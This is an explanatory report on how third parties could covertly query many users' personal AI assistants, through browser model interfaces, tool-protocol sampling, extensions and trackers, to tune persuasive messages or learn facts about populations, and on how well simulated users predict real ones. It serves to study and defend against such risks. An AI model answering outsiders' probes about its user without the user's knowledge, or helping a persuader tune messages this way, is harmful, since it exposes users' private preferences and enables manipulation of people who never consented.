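# Risks when third parties crowdsource optimization signals from many users' local assistants

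## What local assistants are and what outsiders could learn from them

A local assistant is an AI assistant that runs on a user's own phone or computer, or acts from it with help from a remote server. Such assistants search files, draft messages and make bookings, and many draw on what their user has written, read and chosen. An assistant with access to years of someone's messages may be able to guess how that person would react to a new one. A website, app, advertiser or political campaign could therefore ask the assistant instead of the person. Doing this with one assistant is a familiar privacy problem, but by combining answers from a hundred thousand assistants, the asker could find out which wording moves people most, or what a whole population thinks, without any of the users noticing.

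### Generic and personal models

Some on-device models contain no information about the device's owner. Chrome can run a small language model called Gemini Nano on the user's computer. According to Google's *The Prompt API*, the browser downloads the model the first time a website uses it. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that iOS and Android both ship an on-device model, and that every user receives identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

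A model used in this bare form is a generic local model, and an outsider can learn little about people from it. If a million copies receive the same question about a slogan, their answers will differ only because language models pick words with some randomness. The answers carry information about the model and its training text but none about the million users, so the outsider could learn as much by running a single copy.

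A personal model is a local assistant whose answers depend on its user's data. Today, developers usually build one with retrieval, in which software searches the user's files for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, on September 14, 2026, after announcing it in June (Apple, 2026). The examples in the announcement included finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Siri AI can also draft an email in the tone its user normally takes with the recipient. The search index stays on the device. The models run partly on the device and partly on servers where, Apple says, neither it nor anyone else can access the data.

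The assistant also records facts in memory as it works and consults them in later sessions. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that stores a user's medical restriction and later relies on it to propose an appointment. The booking service receives only the chosen time, but that time depends partly on the restriction. Because phone storage is limited, *From Volume to Value* (2026) proposes keeping only the data that bear on the user's preferences. This is a sensible way to save space, but it leaves a compact record of the preferences a persuader would want to know.

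Fine-tuning trains the model itself on the user's history. Geyko and colleagues did this on an iPhone 17 Pro, adding a small set of trainable weights (an adapter) to a model with three billion parameters. Training on a history of 405 product reviews used about half a battery charge, and training on one of 987 reviews drained a full charge before it finished. On a personalization benchmark, the adapters outperformed retrieval alone and did as well as adapters trained on a server. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict how many stars a user gave with a new review, given the user's earlier reviews and ratings. This is close to the question a persuader would ask, but easier, because the new review is in the user's own words and usually reveals their opinion, which a stranger's message would not.

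An assistant that combines data from several sources can reveal more about a user than any single app can. In an example from Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, a music service may have a record that someone is playing a list titled "depressing songs", but an assistant can combine that record with the person's latest text messages to work out how they feel and why. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) notes that agents with memory can infer attributes the user never stated, such as age and sex. An assistant can also reveal a fact without mentioning it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a model's routine answers carry statistical traces of the user memories it holds.

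People care who receives such inferences. Participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) were more comfortable with the AI platform using them than with third-party advertisers or tools doing so, and this gap was the largest effect in their ratings. They had chosen to deal with the platform but not with third parties, meaning anyone other than the user and the assistant's provider. However, about half of the participants found the idea of a third-party tool acting on an inference too abstract to reason about, so any safeguard that relies on their informed consent may not work well.

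### One round of federated learning

Engineers already know how to pool information from many devices without collecting the data on them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced Google's federated learning, the best-known method. For a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, the best training material is what people actually type, but that includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning trains the model on the phones, so the text stays there.

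Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out a typical round. The server selects some devices, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and sends them the current model. Each device trains that model a little further on its own data and returns the changed model, or just the change. The server averages what it receives, updates the shared model and begins the next round with a fresh selection. In the original algorithm, devices with more data count for more:

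w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the model that device k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples on that device, and n is the total number of examples across the devices in the round. If two phones take part, one with 100 examples and one with 300, the server gives the first phone's model a weight of one quarter and the second's three quarters. Avent and colleagues put real rounds at 50 to 5,000 devices, and training at 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

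The same arrangement can answer a simple statistical question without training a model. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) discusses this as federated analytics, the analysis of raw data that stays on users' devices. Counting the yes answers from a hundred thousand assistants is more like federated analytics than training.

A threat model states who might misbehave in a system and what they could do. The usual one for federated learning assumes that the server's operator wants a useful model. *PRoVeFL* (2026) says the server is traditionally assumed to be "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but may study the updates to find out about individuals. The other concern is that dishonest devices may send corrupted updates to damage the model or plant hidden behavior in it. The three main defenses are secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the devices'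 inputs; differential privacy, which adds noise so that one person's data can barely change the result; and robust aggregation, which limits the influence of false or extreme inputs.

Later designs require even less trust in the server. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Google now runs in production. Phones upload encrypted data, and secure hardware on the server does the training that phones used to do. The operator cannot read the uploads, and outsiders can inspect the programs allowed to process them. Although this design treats the operator as untrusted, its purpose is still to give anonymized aggregates to the analyst who asked for them.

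### The aggregator as adversary

Suppose the analyst is the threat. A third party sends each of many assistants a probe (one question or test message). Each assistant returns an optimization signal, which is any value, such as a score, choice or click, that helps show which of several options works better. The aggregator, which receives these signals or their sum, then acts on the result.

The traffic looks much like a round of federated analytics, but the parties' interests are reversed. *PRoVeFL* also considers a malicious server that drops honest updates or skews the weights, which makes the average wrong. An aggregator that aims to persuade needs an accurate average to make its message more effective, and it would lose nothing by discarding names. A device that returns false answers, which counts as an attacker in federated learning, would hinder the persuader here.

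The standard account of privacy does not cover this case. Avent and colleagues list malicious analysts among the possible adversaries, but they divide the privacy problem into how the system computes a result, how much that result reveals about a participating client, and whether the parties can prove that they ran the computation faithfully. A third party that asks a permitted question, receives a correct total and learns nothing about any one client has done nothing wrong in any of these respects.

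Newer work on assistants has the same gap. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) study how AI agents in separate private environments could improve one another by pooling memories, tools and skills as well as weights. They measure leakage either by a differential privacy guarantee or by how well an attacker can recover a record from a client's private data. They also require that every client gain from joining, reasoning that a rational client would otherwise stay out. Neither the leakage measures nor this requirement fits a persuader's survey of assistants, because the persuader recovers no record and the users gain nothing from a federation they may not know they have joined.

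The aggregate can do harm in two ways, and they fall on different people.

Persuasion tuning means changing a message or a model step by step so that it shifts beliefs or behavior more. It puts the people who receive the finished message at risk, and they may not be the people whose assistants answered. A campaign could query assistants in one city and use the answers to tune leaflets for another. People there could receive the leaflets even if they own no assistant or have forbidden theirs to answer strangers.

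Advertisers already test wordings by sending each version to part of an audience and counting the clicks. But those tests expose real people to the message, and some of them may notice, complain or tell a journalist. A test on assistants can run before anyone sees the message, and the tester can discard the versions that would have caused an outcry.

Distribution inference, also called property inference, means learning a property of the population behind the data rather than a fact about one person. An employer might learn what share of workers in a town would accept a pay cut, or a government might learn what share of a religious minority would join a protest. Whoever knows the figure can use it against the whole group, including members whose assistants shared nothing. Such knowledge is not always harmful, and censuses and opinion polls exist to produce it. The harm depends largely on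 who learns the figure and whether the people it describes had any chance to refuse.

### Two wordings of one message

For example, a third party might have two wordings of a message, A and B. If everyone read A, 50% would respond favorably, compared with 51% for B. The third party doesn't know either figure and wants to find out which wording is better by asking users' assistants. In each probe, it sends an assistant one wording and asks whether the user would respond favorably. The assistant answers yes or no, and the aggregator compares the share of yeses for A with the share for B.

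The one-percentage-point gap is deliberately small, but among a million recipients, B would get 10,000 more favorable responses than A, which could decide a close vote. The third party learns almost nothing from a single answer, since a yes to B is hardly more likely than a yes to A. It can detect the difference only by totaling answers from many assistants, and federated systems aim to provide trustworthy totals across many devices.

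The full scenario, in which an outsider probes many assistants, pools their answers and uses them to make a message more persuasive, is hypothetical, but researchers have studied its parts separately. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) compared simulated users' answers with those of the real people behind them. On one question, about sharing a smart thermostat's history, the simulation got four of 54 people wrong but still reproduced the real split of 47 to 7 because the errors cancelled out. Those errors would not have affected an aggregator that needed only the total. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested chatbots that tailored political arguments to each participant. It also tested the use of reward models to predict which replies would be more persuasive and select them. Both studies used information that people had given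 to researchers, and neither sent an outsider's questions to the assistants on people's own phones.

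## How outside parties can query assistants on many devices

A third party can collect information from many users' assistants through four channels. A website can question the generic model built into a browser. One protocol lets a tool maker question the model the user has chosen, which may be personalized. Browser extensions and trackers, the other two channels, can read the user's conversations without questioning the model.

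| Channel | What the third party gets | Whose agreement it needs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser interface | Answers from a generic local model | The website's; users can switch the model off | In Chrome on desktop since May 2026 |
| Tool connection | Answers from the user's chosen model, possibly a personal one | The user's, but only as a recommendation | Still works, but deprecated and supported by few apps |
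| Browser extension | Pages and chats that the user has open | The user's, at installation | In use, including by malicious extensions |
| Tracker on a chatbot site | Conversation titles and sometimes prompts | The site operator's, and sometimes the user's through a cookie banner | Common |

### Browser interfaces

Chrome 148, which Chrome for Developers (2026) announced on May 5, lets web pages send prompts to Gemini Nano through the Prompt API. A page's script checks whether the device can run the model, opens a session, sends a prompt and receives text. Opening a session can start downloading the model, so Google tells developers to check first that the user has interacted with the page. The script can also restrict the form of the reply. In one of Google's examples, it asks whether a post is about pottery and accepts only true or false.

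A campaign's website could use the same kind of request to ask whether the reader would respond favorably to wording A, then send the reply to its own server. But the reply would contain nothing about the reader, because Gemini Nano is a generic local model, which the browser shares across sites according to Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026).

A site can make the answer personal only by supplying the personal data itself. For example, a shop could put a customer's order history into the prompt and ask how that customer would respond to an offer. But the shop already has the history and could run the same simulation on its own servers. Running it in the browser only saves the shop the computing cost, because each customer's computer would simulate its owner.

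Any secure website can run the model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit, according to the security company TrendAI in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reports that Chrome began downloading the model automatically in the spring. This annoyed some users, though they can turn off on-device AI in the browser's settings. Employers can block it with a policy setting, according to Bogadi (2026) in *Intent to Ship*, the notice in which Google's team proposed releasing the interface to all users. *Intent to Ship* also records that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the interface and that Microsoft planned to ship it in Edge with a different model.

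Hardware currently limits the reach of this channel more than consent does. According to Google's documentation, the interface requires a desktop computer with at least 22 GB of free storage and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or a main processor with four cores and 16 GB of memory. An advertisement loaded from another company's site also can't use the interface unless the host page gives it access.

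Chrome may soon offer an interface even closer to what a persuader would want. In November 2026, Dobler reported in *Chrome testet die Decisions API für lokale Entscheidungsmodelle* that Chrome was testing an interface in which a local model picks from a set of options. A pick between two wordings has the form of an optimization signal, but a generic local model's pick still reflects only the model's own preference.

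### Whether the browser's model will stay generic

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops web standards, and its Technical Architecture Group (TAG) reviews proposed additions. Chrome's team asked the group to review the Prompt API in May 2025. The review record, W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), opens with the team's assurance that the model is never trained on data specific to the local user and cannot access such data. The team added that it was repeating this in as many places as possible because people sometimes got it wrong.

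Some reviewers doubted that this would last. At a meeting in August 2025, Marcos Cáceres suggested that a model might be tuned to its user's preferences and said it was unclear whether anything could prevent that. Earlier that day, Cáceres had seen text from an input field that used Apple Intelligence appear in a ChatGPT history. A second reviewer thought this was a bug, while a third thought it might be a feature, since some users would want a record. The third reviewer argued that a complete ban on saving data made sense only in private browsing. The second then proposed a narrower rule that would let a browser save data unless doing so changed how the model operated in ways that might affect privacy.

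Websites learn nothing from a log that only the user can open, but if the model consults the log when it answers, its answers could reveal something about the user to every site that queries it.

The group reviewing the proposal published a critical comment on August 26, but Domenic Denicola, responding for the proposal, pointed out that it quoted passages that did not exist. The next day Lola (2025) apologized on the group's behalf and withdrew its resolution. Cáceres (2025) posted a replacement in November, in which the group reported that it had failed to reach consensus. The group raised concerns about shifting computing costs onto users and about sites identifying people by their model's version or download progress. It did not repeat the worry about models tuned to their users, so that remains the view of individual reviewers.

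The replacement comment also criticized the assumption that the model runs on the device. Grant (2025), another participant on the proposal's side, had told the group that Chrome and Edge used only on-device models but that a browser could comply with the design using only cloud services. As Cáceres noted, users often pay for cloud models by subscription. If a browser passed a website's question to the user's subscribed assistant, with its memory of past chats, the website could query a personal model through the Prompt API.

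The draft Writing Assistance APIs, a companion specification to the Prompt API, cover tasks such as summarizing and rewriting text. Section 6.4 forbids browsers from training models on user input or storing that input where models can access it. Denicola cited the draft's privacy provisions in defense of the Prompt API too, and told the reviewers that the specification required browsers to retain no data.

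If a browser fine-tuned its models on user input, or stored that input as a memory the models could consult, the same true-or-false reply could carry a signal about the user, and any site the user visited could collect it. Whether the browser channel can carry personal signals therefore depends on the rule.

The ban on feeding user data into a model is a fairly fragile safeguard, because its text is still a draft and compliance depends on browser makers. When the reviewers asked how anyone would enforce it, Denicola answered that a browser simply doesn't feed the data in. Google's assurance is broader than the ban, since it covers any user-specific data on the device and not only what people type. But it describes Chrome's model in 2025 and does not bind Google's later products or other browsers.

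On many phones, Chrome's plans for Android would also make the model's answers depend on a second company's decisions. In May 2025, one reviewer understood that Chrome was avoiding the operating system's model partly because it might mix inputs from different sites. By April 2026, according to Bogadi, the team was building an Android prototype on that kind of model. This would not necessarily make the answers personal, because Android currently gives every user the same weights. But whether they stay generic would depend on how the operating system handles its model as well as on the browser.

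### Tool connections

The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect assistants to outside services such as calendars, shops and booking sites. The company that provides a service runs a program called a server, which communicates with a client in the assistant's app. Usually the assistant sends a request and the server responds, but a feature called sampling also lets the server send a prompt to the user's model and receive its reply.

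Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) specifies what such a request may contain. The server writes the messages and can suggest a type of model and a system prompt, which gives the model its general instructions. It can also ask the client to add context from the server's own connection or from every server connected to the assistant, though the default is to add none. If someone had connected an email account, a calendar and a shop, the broadest setting would let the shop request an answer that draws on the email and calendar. The client may narrow or ignore the request for context without telling the server.

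Of the four channels, sampling comes closest to the probe described earlier. A shop could ask each customer's assistant which of two offers the customer would prefer, without paying for the computing. But if the client added no context and the model had no memory or fine-tuning of its own, the answer would not be personal, because the shop would just be sending its prompt to a generic model.

The protocol also recommends that apps let a person review each request and refuse it, edit the prompt, and check the reply before the server receives it. This would make covert probing difficult, since a user who had asked to track a parcel would see a question about how they would react to a slogan. However, the specification uses "should" for this recommendation, which is weaker than "must", and the user might see nothing in an app that doesn't follow it.

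The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling in the version of July 28, 2026, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate roots sampling and logging* gives low adoption as a reason and attributes it partly to the difficulty of building the feature properly, with human approval and security checks, the safeguards that made sampling acceptable. The maintainers can't remove sampling until at least twelve months after the July release. They will remove the settings that request extra context at the same time or earlier.

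The same version lets a server make requests only while it is handling one from the client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool maker therefore can't contact a hundred thousand assistants whenever it wants, and has to wait for each user, or the user's assistant, to call the tool. This would slow down a survey run through a little-used tool but would hardly affect one run through a popular tool.

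The maintainers advise developers who relied on sampling to call a model provider directly and pay for it themselves. A tool maker that does so is again querying a generic model, unless it adds data it holds about the user.

Ordinary tool calls will continue, however, and they can carry personal signals without any special feature, as the scheduling assistant's choice of appointment time did. For example, a travel service could describe the same hotel in two ways to different assistants and record which description led to more bookings. Each booking would look normal to the user, and the service would need no additional permission. The signal would be less direct than an answer to a question, and it might reflect how the model responds to wording more than what the user prefers.

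Chatbot memory is another risk. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have shown how personal details kept across sessions can reach outsiders.

### Extensions and add-ons

A browser extension is a program users install to add functions to their browser, and many extensions can read the pages the user opens. If one of those pages is a chatbot, the extension may be able to read the conversation. Bekos and colleagues cite a report on malicious extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. They also cite Vekaria and colleagues, who audited nine extensions with generative AI features and found that extensions could send out sensitive page content, including what users had typed into forms.

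Third parties also write add-on apps and skills for assistants, which give them a similar route from inside the assistant. The best-studied examples are the apps that outside developers build for ChatGPT, and Bekos and colleagues cite two studies of the data those apps collect. With either route, the user agrees once, at installation, usually because the add-on does something useful. The user learns little at that point about what the add-on's maker may later do with the text it can see.

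Extensions can also give the browser's model information about the user that it lacks. Chrome offered the Prompt API to extensions before it offered it to websites, and one use Google suggests is an extension that turns event details on web pages into calendar entries. The same design would let an extension give the local model text from a user's pages and ask it a question about the user. Together, the extension and the generic model would behave like a personal model. Section 6.4 would not prevent this, because the extension would supply the text with each prompt and the browser would neither train on it nor store it.

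### What trackers on chatbot sites collect

Two studies from 2026 measured how much of users' conversations already reaches third parties through trackers, which are scripts from advertising and analytics companies that website operators embed in their pages.

Bekos and colleagues, at Stony Brook University, tested 42 platforms between May 6 and May 20, 2026. Twenty-five were general chatbots, and 17 were for health, legal or educational questions. The researchers created accounts, submitted set prompts by hand and recorded all outgoing traffic. On the general platforms, they asked about the weather and then asked for a dentist in a named neighborhood. On the specialized platforms, they asked questions that people might want to keep private, such as one about immigration status. They then searched the traffic for each prompt and for the title the platform gave the conversation.

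One study found that 21 of 42 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the prompts word for word. Specialized platforms leaked titles about as often as general ones (eight of 17, compared with 13 of 25). Health chatbots sent trackers a prompt in which the test user described feeling anxious and sleeping badly. Of the 13 general platforms that leaked content, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on eight of those 11, the same company received both the address and the conversation content.

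To find out how this happened, the team repeated the test on nine platforms with a modified browser that logged every script's actions. In most cases the trackers read the page's title, as they do on any website. On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot's title summarizes what the user has just asked. All nine platforms leaked the title when the user returned to an earlier conversation, and six leaked the title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a prompt. Since the trackers were mostly doing what they do elsewhere, the findings suggest that many of the leaks were accidental. Some were easy to fix. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study, and a legal chatbot changed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

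In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined fewer services than the Stony Brook team, but under more conditions. They studied the websites of nine prominent services and the Android apps of the eight that had one. They varied cookie choices, subscription levels and privacy settings, whereas the Stony Brook team had accepted all cookies. They identified 44 third-party organizations, and every service used at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation material such as addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots.

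Some trackers ran only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. But refusing those cookies was not always enough to prevent tracking, according to Aniketh Girish, one of the researchers, in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), a summary of early results from four of the services. Girish added that users would see nothing in the interface to indicate what was happening.

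A third study, *Tracking Conversations*, tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that 17 shared some information with at least one third party, while three sent the full text of the conversation. The figures from the three studies are not directly comparable because each counted different kinds of disclosure. All three found that such sharing is common, but they don't show what the recipients did with the information. The early IMDEA report acknowledged that it had no evidence of trackers reading conversations, and ndurner stressed this in *LeakyLM* when arguing that the report was more dramatic than its evidence.

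Most of these services run their models in the cloud, but moving the model onto the device would not by itself stop the leaks, because they occur in the web page. If a site built a chat window on Chrome's local model, any trackers on the page could still read the prompts and titles. An assistant built into the operating system has no web page for these scripts to read, so its conversations would be safer from them unless its maker embedded third-party analytics in the app, as some makers of Android chatbots have done.

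Trackers are also less useful for persuasion than for learning about a population. They can record what people ask about, so a company that receives titles from many platforms could count how many users are worried about their jobs or immigration status. The traffic is concentrated enough for this, since four companies received more than 70% of the tracker requests from the general chatbots in the Stony Brook study. But a tracker can't measure how someone would respond to a particular wording. To learn that, the company would need a site that showed people different wordings, as advertisers already do in their tests.

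### No documented case of systematic probing

As of early December 2026, no public report describes a third party that queried personal models on many people's devices and pooled the answers. The documented cases involve either querying a model that has no information about its user or collecting conversations without querying a model.

No channel yet seems to both reach many users and return personal answers. Chrome's interface reaches many computers but returns generic answers. Sampling could return personal answers, but few apps supported it. Ordinary tool calls may do both as more people let assistants shop and make bookings for them.

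The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The tracker studies found leaks by searching outgoing traffic for text the researchers had typed. That method would miss an assistant's choice between two hotel descriptions, because the choice contains none of the user's words.

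## How well an assistant's answers predict its user's

Answers from a hundred thousand personal models would be useful to a third party only if they carried information about the users. How much they carry depends partly on the question. For example, a charity choosing between two fundraising letters could ask each assistant to predict whether its user would donate after reading letter A, to score the letter out of ten on the user's behalf, or to report whether the user donated after last year's letter.

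### Simulating, rating and reporting

The assistant has to predict whether the user would donate, using what it knows about the user and about people in general. The user may never see the letter or learn that anyone asked. A wrong prediction partly protects the user's privacy, but the charity may then treat the user based on false beliefs about them.

The charity could check a predicted donation against its accounts, but it can't check a letter's rating out of ten against anything the user does later. The assistant's own idea of a good letter can therefore shape the rating without anyone noticing. One rating reveals little about the user, though ratings for hundreds of letters would reveal their tastes.

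An assistant that reports whether its user donated last year doesn't have to predict anything. Reports are therefore the most accurate of these signals, but they also reduce the user's privacy the most, because they disclose a true fact that the user can't take back. They cover only messages the user has already received, so the charity can't use them to test a new letter before sending it.

The best evidence on ratings is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users put the four models in roughly the right order overall, but they matched individual judgments far less well than people matched their own.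 An option's position on the screen also affected the simulated users' choices more than it affected people's, though a third party could reduce this bias by shuffling the order.

One of the four models had learned from each participant's own past ratings, and another from everyone's pooled ratings. People liked the personalized model only slightly more than the pooled one. This suggests that much of what ratings capture is shared by most people, which would make an individual user's assistant less valuable to the asker.

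### Predicting one person

Researchers call a simulation of a specific person a digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys and experiments. In the current version of the study, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and had it predict each participant's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, excluding any that overlapped with the material.

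| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details predicted people's answers barely better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the remaining gap between the predictions' accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. An assistant might not need two hours of material, since accuracy was still 67.1% with 80% of the interview removed. But the extra material did not improve predictions of choices in economic games played for real money. This matters for the charity, which wants donations more than favorable opinions.

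Tests on less familiar questions have gone worse. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset by Toubia and colleagues, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Twins built from it reached 72% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with about 82% for the same people answering twice. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. Twins with the full record scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins that had only demographic details and 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

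The full record helped somewhat in telling people apart, but the twins' answers still correlated with the humans' at only 0.20 on average, and less on political topics. The twins' answers were also closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the humans they represented. Park and colleagues found the reverse with their most detailed twins, which agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 64%. They used a newer model, but their questions may also have been easier to answer from the material. About one in ten of the answers appeared directly in the interviews, and about four in ten could be inferred from them.

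*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) helps explain the difference. The researchers split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Using data in which people answered the same questions twice, they estimated that 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable and the rest was noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

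This comparison also roughly measures how much better a report can be than a simulation. The twins did much better on questions about which policies people supported than on other questions, probably because their records covered related views. Similarly, an assistant that has seen its user's past donations might predict the user's response to another fundraising appeal but have little evidence about how the user would respond to an unfamiliar slogan.

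How the assistant stores what it knows makes a smaller difference. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the first part of an interview to predict what 188 people said later in it. Predictions were slightly better from a memory of about 100 words that kept concrete facts than from one that described the person's traits. The full record of what the person had said worked better than either. The differences were about one to four points on a 100-point scale, and the concrete memory scored only 26.

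All of these records came from interviews or surveys. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, the best-known twins rely on data that researchers collected to build them. An assistant instead has its user's messages, bookings and searches. These show what people do as well as what they say, but they may contain nothing relevant to a third party's question.

### Simulated reactions to persuasion

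A persuader needs to know how a message would change someone's mind, which is harder to predict than their current opinion. Two papers from June 2026 studied simulations of such changes.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid" with people who reported their belief after every message. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then partly drifted back. The researchers then replaced the people with language models that started from stated beliefs.

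These simulated listeners were too easily moved by weak persuasion. On average, their beliefs moved further when a persuader merely repeated that the proposition was true or false than when GPT-5 argued for or against it. In one case, a listener's belief moved by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 after GPT-5's arguments and by 0.89 after repetition. Ordinary simulated listeners ranked repetition second among six persuaders, ahead of several leading models. They were also easier to move in one direction than the other on the same proposition. A third party that tuned its messages on listeners like these could end up with slogans that work mainly on language models.

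The researchers also built a listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs whose probabilities change by a fixed rule after each message. This listener ranked repetition last and scored close to real participants on human likeness. However, a language model assigned those scores, and the network predicted where people's beliefs ended up hardly better than the ordinary listeners did. The researchers also assumed that repetition does not persuade, without testing this on people.

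In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model played the court and received the evidence in three batches. The models convicted more often when the strongest evidence against the defendant came first, though an ideal reasoner would reach the same verdict whatever the order. People often show a similar bias toward early evidence.

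Large models could also follow formulas for several biases in human reasoning, such as clinging to an initial view. Small models, including an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, could not do so consistently without extra training. The iPhone model that Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned has only three billion parameters, so an assistant that runs entirely on a phone may simulate persuasion poorly even if it has plenty of data about its user.

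Cheng and colleagues also fitted one of these formulas to the past verdicts of the judge in each court session. With stronger models, the fitted formula reproduced the real verdicts more often than a description of the judge did. Predicting someone's reaction may therefore require examples of how they have responded to evidence before, which an assistant's notes on its user's preferences might not include.

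### When errors cancel in an average

An aggregator can tolerate many mistakes about individuals if they cancel out, as they did in the smart-thermostat study. But if 10% of assistants wrongly answered yes and none wrongly answered no, the share of yes answers would be ten percentage points too high, even though 90% of the answers were right.

Suppose that all assistants share an error b, and that the answers also vary individually around that shared error with variance σ². If the individual variations are independent, the expected squared error of an average over n assistants is

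b² + σ²/n

Only the random error shrinks as the number of answers grows. If half the public would say yes and the assistants overstate that share by 3 percentage points, the random error is typically about 5 points with a hundred answers and 0.05 points with a million. The shared error is 3 points in both cases.

Large samples can therefore make a wrong result look certain. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share is 40% but the model's simulated answers average 60%. With about 18 simulated answers, the confidence interval is already too narrow to contain the true figure.

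A comparison between two wordings is less vulnerable, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. In the earlier example, 50% of people would respond favorably to wording A and 51% to wording B. If the assistants overstated both figures by ten points, the third party would see 60% and 61% and still choose B. But if the assistants also favored A's style by two points, the third party would see 62% and 61%, and collecting more answers would only make it more confident in the wrong choice.

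*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of this kind of error cancels when populations are compared. Six language models simulated answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. Comparing two countries removed this constant part, but the average error fell only from 20 percentage points to 17. The paper compared populations answering the same question. Comparing wordings could cancel more or less of the error, depending on how much the model's preferences among wordings differ from the public's.

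### A million assistants built on one model

If a million assistants run on the same base model, its biases affect all of their answers. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how simulated users tend to respond like polite, cooperative assistants. Peng and colleagues' twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive than their human counterparts did, so a poll of such twins would understate opposition to it.

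Across all 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would be roughly as accurate. Adding more twins with the same bias would not make the average more accurate.

Using assistants from several companies would help little. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models from six developers on 961 survey questions, without giving them any individual's data. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents, meaning that its average squared error equaled that of a random sample of 23 people. All sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents, but would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the next best erred in the same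 direction 93% of the time.

Real answers were far more valuable. For poll questions asked within the previous five weeks, the earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents. This favors reports over simulations, since accurate reports contain what people did rather than a model's guess. Real answers can also correct simulations. Zerhoudi estimated the models' bias in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five others, which reduced the average error from 19 points to 13. A persuader could similarly test a few messages on real people and use the results to correct its assistants' answers. Shared bias therefore makes covert polling less reliable but does not rule it out.

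A persuader may not need personal assistants to predict how people will respond. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that runs on a laptop, uses no individual records and correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. Personal assistants would be worth reaching only if their answers predicted people's responses better than these methods do.

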